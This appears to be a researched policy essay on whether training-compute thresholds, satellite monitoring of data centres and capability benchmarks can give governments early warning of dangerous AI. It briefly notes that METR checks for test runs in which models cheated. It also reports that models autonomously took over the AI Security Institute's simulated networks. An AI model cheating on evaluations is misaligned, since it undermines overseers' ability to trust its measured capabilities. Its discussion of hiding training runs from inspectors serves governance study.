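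To estimate the number of chips from a building's power, the researchers need to know which chips are inside. Suppose one Abilene building holds Nvidia's GB200 chips. For a site like this, Epoch AI assumes by default that total power is 1.4 times the power for computing, which leaves 105 megawatts for computing. Each chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so the building has room for about 50,000 chips. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One GB200 chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so the building would provide roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents.

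Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computing power in megawatts are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. At a Google site in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But these checks make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted it to fit some of the same reference figures. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

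Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have reason to copy these buildings.

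### Horinger, a site in a less open country

American companies publish a lot about their data centres, and local governments put permits online. Capacity is harder to check in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant doesn't file the annual reports that American regulators require of listed companies, and several large landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange.

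In November 2026, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* applied Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

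They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seems to rise from a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation, and judging by a public notice, the fourth appeared to be finished but not yet in use.

At Horinger, the cooling towers make AI buildings look different from ordinary ones, at least while nobody is trying to disguise them. Western analysts who saw Iraq's plant at Tarmiya before 1991 had no comparable way to tell what the building was for.

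The estimate of the chips is much less certain than that of the buildings. Cottier and Bye had to infer the type of chip from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after Huawei sells it. They estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the conclusion that Horinger is far behind doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the chips.

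The site's history, in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, also gives an idea of the warning that construction provides:

| Date | What happened | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing began | 0 |
| June 2025 | First AI building in operation | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building in operation | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building in operation | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Fourth building starts | 104,000 |
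| February 2028 (estimate) | Fifth AI building starts | 141,000 |

Someone who noticed the land clearing would have had 20 months before the first AI building began to run. The last building on the list was under construction in August 2026, about 18 months before its expected start. But the wait varied widely among its neighbours. Two AI buildings were structurally complete, or nearly so, in February 2025, yet one was running by June 2025 and the other not until May 2026.

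Satellites can show, a year or more ahead, that a company will have the computing capacity to cross a legal threshold, but they can't show whether it has crossed it. Once the capacity exists, training a particular model can take far less time. If all the chips at Horinger worked on a single training run at 40 per cent of full speed, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days and 10²⁶ in about 18 days. Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ in a little over a day.

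### Whose chips are they?

Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's computing power may not show which AI developer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, often under secret terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

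| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then, so most of the world's AI compute was held by others or used for other work.

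The estimates depend heavily on what companies disclose or what leaks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gives nearly the same result for 2025 but a result about a third higher for 2024.

The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud services in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year. A campus that Amazon built in Indiana, largely or entirely for Anthropic, provides some physical evidence. Epoch AI estimates that it held about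 470,000 H100-equivalents, or some 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total.

The figures were also more than eight months old when they came out. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and at that rate it would have grown another 2.6-fold by the day of publication.

Even if we know who is using the chips, we may not know what they are using them for. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for inference, meaning running its models for customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. But the law counts the compute used to train a particular model. At 40 per cent of full speed, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours, so a training run of that size could easily go unnoticed among its other work. Counting missile launchers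 under SALT I posed a similar problem, because satellites could reveal the number of silos but not the number of warheads inside them.

### Checking the work itself

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. Heim and Koessler see this as an advantage of counting compute, since the company could confirm a developer's total without revealing how the developer's model works. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do, to find out what Chinese users do with compute and how they get around export controls.

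Asking the owner of the chips to confirm a developer's figure would work best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get much of theirs from their own parent companies, so a regulator would be asking the same business twice. The same applies to a government that trains models in its own data centres.

Researchers have proposed building the checks into the hardware. A chip, or a device attached to it, would keep a tamper-resistant record of the chip's work and save occasional snapshots of the model in training. The developer would declare its training runs, and an inspector would repeat the calculations for a few short, randomly chosen stretches. If the results matched the snapshots, the inspector could be fairly confident that the chips had done what the developer said. Recent AI chips can already prove cryptographically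 which software they started with, but the whole system remains a research project. Engineers would have to protect it from an owner who can open the machine, and developers would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets. None of the laws in the table requires it.

Inspectors would also have to account for the compute that developers didn't declare as training, much as nuclear inspectors account for missing plutonium. At 40 per cent of full speed, a site as large as Horinger does about 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A 5 per cent error in the inspectors' annual total would be 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide an entire training run at the American threshold. At a site the size of Colossus 2, an error of less than half a per cent would be enough. Inspectors could do better by checking continuously, or by looking at how the chips communicate, because a large training run needs thousands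 of them to exchange data constantly and serving customers usually doesn't. A treaty that capped training compute would need checks of this kind, since satellite images would show only that a country had the chips to break it.

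## Does training compute still show what an AI system can do?

A verified count of training operations is useful to outsiders only if they can infer something about the finished model from it. They still can for the most capable models, because the developers of those models got ahead mainly by using more compute. But a low count is weak evidence that a model is harmless, since developers can often match an existing model with far less training compute than the original needed.

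### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they estimated the training compute and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody publishes how much compute those models use while they work. They then fitted this equation:

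ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here p is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer effect captures a company's own advantages (its "secret sauce"), and the remainder captures whatever was specific to one model. If a model would otherwise score 50 per cent, ten times as much compute raises the predicted score to about 69 per cent.

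The equation also converts better methods into an equivalent amount of compute. For the same developer and amount of compute, the latest models scored 0.69 higher on the left-hand scale than the earliest ones. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

| What Mertens and colleagues compared | Difference in compute |
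|---|---|
| The top-scoring model early and late in the period | Close to 5,000 times more |
| Early and late models with the same score, after allowing for developer | 7.5 times less |
| Developers of smaller models, at the same score | Up to 61 times less |
| The cheapest model to reach a modest score, early and late | Up to 8,000 times less |

All four figures can be true because they describe different models. The 5,000-fold increase is from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the early leader, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The 8,000-fold fall is in the compute needed to score only 15 per cent, and the model that does so with the least compute will be the most efficient model from an efficient developer. Shared progress of 7.5 times multiplied by a developer advantage of 61 is already about 460, and models from the same developer can differ by another factor of 41. Among the ten major developers alone, the fall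 was 50-fold.

At the frontier, compute matters more than the other factors. The score rose from 30 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's scale. Extra compute alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress and OpenAI's own methods added about another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on a third-party website's estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Epoch AI has listed the later Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, compute grew by a factor of about 630 at most. By the same equation, this growth would still account for 2.2 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

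In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a model could score after all its later training, given the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know. For each of six tests, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed. A ceiling fitted to one period held up well in the next for four of the tests, but the ceiling for mathematics kept rising. Most of these periods lasted only three months, however. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would improve only 1.8-fold in three months, so a ceiling that looks stable from one quarter to the next could still change a lot in two years.

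### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute developers need for the same result. If reaching a benchmark score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10²⁴ now, efficiency has risen fivefold. Multiplying actual compute by the efficiency gain gives "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed for the same result with the old methods.

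One way to estimate the gain is to fit an equation to data from many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any moment, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, says this could have badly distorted the estimate.

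Another way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a trend line through them. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) did this at a range of scores for models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. But some lines had only two or three models, and estimates from individual lines ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year.

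A critic in the comments suspected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections have held up better, including that developers may tune newer models to the tests and that newer models often use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the critic forecast that the training compute needed to reach one score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

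Two papers from autumn 2026 give lower figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model.

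| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | about 2.5-fold | Mainly the compute needed to answer questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 2.5-fold | Training to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | A best guess for all stages of training |
| Scher | 16-fold or 60-fold | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

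Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. Scher's figures describe how quickly others catch up after one developer reaches a score. Later developers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on text the leading model generated. The first developer to reach a new capability has none of these advantages, so frontier efficiency may improve more slowly.

The apparent importance of better methods also depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because older methods could reach it with a little more compute. When the target is hard, older methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain almost everything.

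Developers could narrow the range because they know how much compute their own models used. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could help resolve. For now, outsiders can see data centres being built, but they mostly have to guess how much more efficiently the owners will use each chip.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

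*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced these gains by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Even after adding improvements they hadn't tested themselves, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

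Most of the missing gain appeared when the experiments varied the size of the models. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening at that rate, the total gain at 2023 levels of compute is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88 per cent of that gain.

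This extrapolates a long way, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP (fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM) to models trained with about 10²³. The exact total is not very stable, since a conference abstract, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, puts it at 6,930-fold. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect in their own data and found it negligible.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a group with little compute gains much less from a published method than a large company does, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Both would make it easier to govern AI by counting chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that progress at a fixed model size and amount of data is only about 1.6-fold a year.

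That seems hard to reconcile with an 8,000-fold fall in the compute needed for modest scores. But the experiments focused on model design and training methods, and did not test better data or learning from a stronger model. Small models have probably gained most from these. A group with few chips can use them too, provided that somebody with many chips has already trained a stronger model.

### What this does to the warning

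Efficiency gains multiply the effect of growth in compute. In the earlier example, a metric at 1 per cent of the danger level grows fourfold a year. If that metric is compute and efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. It then reaches the danger level in ln(100)/ln(12), or about 1.9 years, instead of 3.3.

The table also shows how long it takes before developers can match a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) without crossing the American and European thresholds.

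| Yearly efficiency gain | A hundredfold gap closes, with compute growing fourfold a year | Matching the model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Matching the model takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | Never | Never |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.8 years | 5 months | 1 year |

In the earlier example, a government that took two years to act still had its rule in place sixteen months before the capability arrived. With a threefold efficiency gain, the capability arrives almost two months before the rule.

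The 0.8-year figure is best treated as a worst case, because it applies a catch-up rate to a capability nobody has reached yet. Catch-up rates are appropriate for the last two columns. At Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 after seven months using less training compute than the American threshold. A threshold may therefore give useful warning of the first dangerous model but very little warning of later ones.

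### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding.

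The saving came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then they found ways to reward models for reasoning through problems, and a small amount of this training could replace a lot of pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later stages, about a ninth of the original total.

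OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time, when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months.

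A saving like this can't last long. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for these later stages tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pretraining compute, they would reach 100 per cent in eight months, and after that further increases would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. In the meantime, anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by the size of its latest training run would have wrongly concluded that it was going backwards.

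OpenAI's total spending on research compute would have given a better signal. It was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its rival MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. These are shares of money rather than operations, and the error bars are wide, but final runs account for a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

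Laws that set training-compute thresholds count the final training run, which is the cheapest part of the work. A competitor that learns from the leader which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments and pay for little more than that run.

### The models of 2026

Epoch AI's forecast seems to have been right. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI Loops 101* (2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10²⁷, for GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but only a quarter of the figure Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. If their figure were correct, OpenAI's training runs would still be shrinking. Outsiders' estimates of the compute behind a famous model can differ by a factor of eight or more.

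In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. The models Anthropic places below 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the frontier when they came out, but a reply to the post suggests that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

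Two leading developers released competing models in the same year with training compute that differed by a factor of about ten. The larger run may well have produced the better model, but a regulator could not have known from training compute alone that the models from the smaller runs were also among the most capable.

The post calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal would let developers publish new methods because it assumes governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption becomes harder to defend as the methods require smaller clusters. Based on the earlier estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, a data centre a fifth of its size could do 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

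### Compute that nobody counts

Reinforcement learning at least appears in the totals that California and New York require. Two other sources of capability mostly do not.

What an AI system can do also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses after training. A trained model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that works for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American order attaches any duty to inference.

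Training a smaller model and running it for longer is most attractive to somebody who needs few answers. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ operations, and working a thousand times longer makes up for the smaller training run. Each answer then takes 10¹⁸ operations. A company with a billion questions to answer would do better to train the larger model, because the extra inference exceeds the saving in training after about 100 million answers. A criminal group that wanted a thousand answers would need only 10²¹ operations, a tiny fraction of what it saved in training.

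Some capabilities may need so much inference compute that only a large data centre could supply it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that governments might already be monitoring those sites. Such monitoring helps less once a dangerous model exists, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

The other source is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger, stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Adding it would be awkward, since a hundred small models might share one teacher. The teacher might also belong to another company. As an example, Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more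 than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

When a developer distills a small model from a stronger one, the compute that made the small model possible may be counted in another developer's total, perhaps in another country and a year earlier. Distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the strongest existing model.

### Is a first filter good enough?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds as shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary of her argument, thresholds assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk, but Hooker found that the relationship changes and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore the capabilities people can get out of a model after training. Defenders, including Heim and Koessler, reply that thresholds are only a first filter.

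Hooker was right about the relationship between training compute and capability. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used about a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Mertens and colleagues found that large training runs produce the highest scores, but this doesn't justify a fixed compute threshold, because they didn't show that models from small runs are harmless. Their data also end before reasoning models became common.

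The defenders' reply holds up better in Europe than in America. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ probably still covers most leading models, though it also covers many others. The American threshold of 10²⁶ now misses most of Anthropic's models for the year. Anthropic would still have duties under California's law if it trained even one model above the threshold, but a company that reached the same capability without exceeding it would have none.

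Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ in about four years if efficiency tripled each year, or in two years if it rose tenfold each year. Each cut would bring in smaller developers and smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Barnett expects the approach to fail if a single consumer chip can ever train a dangerous model. Barnett also thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research into better methods. To enforce that, Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which would be a much weaker check than counting chips.

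## Can AI capability be measured directly, early enough to warn?

Training compute is no longer enough to determine what a model can do, so outsiders also test models directly, although this gives a later warning. But on most benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the best models get close to full marks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. After that, the benchmark no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Two summary measures are designed to track progress for longer. One uses tasks of very different lengths, and the other combines many benchmarks into a single score.

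### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced software engineers and other specialists to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

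chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 10-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the time on 160-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

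In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

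That is about tenfold growth a year. Suppose the dangerous capability arrives when models can do tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. A 40-hour horizon would have to grow 50-fold to reach that, which would take about 20 months. A government that needed two years to measure, report and respond would be about four months late.

Any single horizon estimate has a large margin of error. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current pace. The interval was wide because the tests contained few long tasks. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable until it had longer tasks. Long tasks are expensive to make. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound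 AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months this would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and outsiders lack the data to check whether it did.

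A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons keep doubling at the same rate past 30 minutes, AI may be improving faster than before.

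### One score from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose models A and B took an easy benchmark, while B and C took a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and this makes it possible to compare A with C. Epoch AI does the same with 41 benchmarks at once, using a curve for each:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

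C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. One version of GPT-5 mini, for example, has an index score of 142. It scored 78 per cent on a set of mock mathematics competition problems and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one, which gives a probability distribution over each model's possible scores instead of a best estimate with an interval around it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and people can compare models directly. For example, the new method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per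 cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports these figures and adds that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That lead is small compared with the error. Under the old method, the interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was nearly seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. Astra's score has also varied between Epoch AI's own publications. Bogaart and colleagues give 169, while Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166. Lee also scored models by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so a regulator worried about software attacks and relying on the overall score could have examined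 the wrong model first.

The curve never quite reaches 100 per cent, so a model that answered every question correctly would appear to have infinite capability. Clipping avoids this by replacing perfect scores with slightly lower ones, but Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement affects the results. On the curve, the step from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent is as large as the step from 50 to 83 per cent. A warning depends on the strongest models, which are also the most likely to get perfect scores.

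Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection that applies to both measures. Saying that AI is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such units. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April, while METR's measure sped up by 40 per cent in October. Epoch AI's data include a model from November 2025, about 19 months after the April change.

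Both measures also rely heavily on work that software can check, which is where models do best. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index. High scores could therefore cause false alarms about jobs that need judgement. They are a better guide to hacking, since an attacker can quickly see whether a break-in has worked.

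### Two tests that lasted less than a year

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The March result alone gave no reason to expect such scores within eight months.

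The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The network was hardened against attack and had no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The conditions were still easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute will need a harder test to measure any further improvement.

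Forecasts have gone out of date as quickly as tests. One research group measures the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, but even the lowest figure is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

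### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Part of the abruptness comes from how people score long tasks. Suppose a break-in takes r independent steps, the model completes each with probability q, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole task is then q^r. The table gives this chance for 20 steps, along with the average number of steps the model completes before it fails or finishes.

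| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 16.3 |

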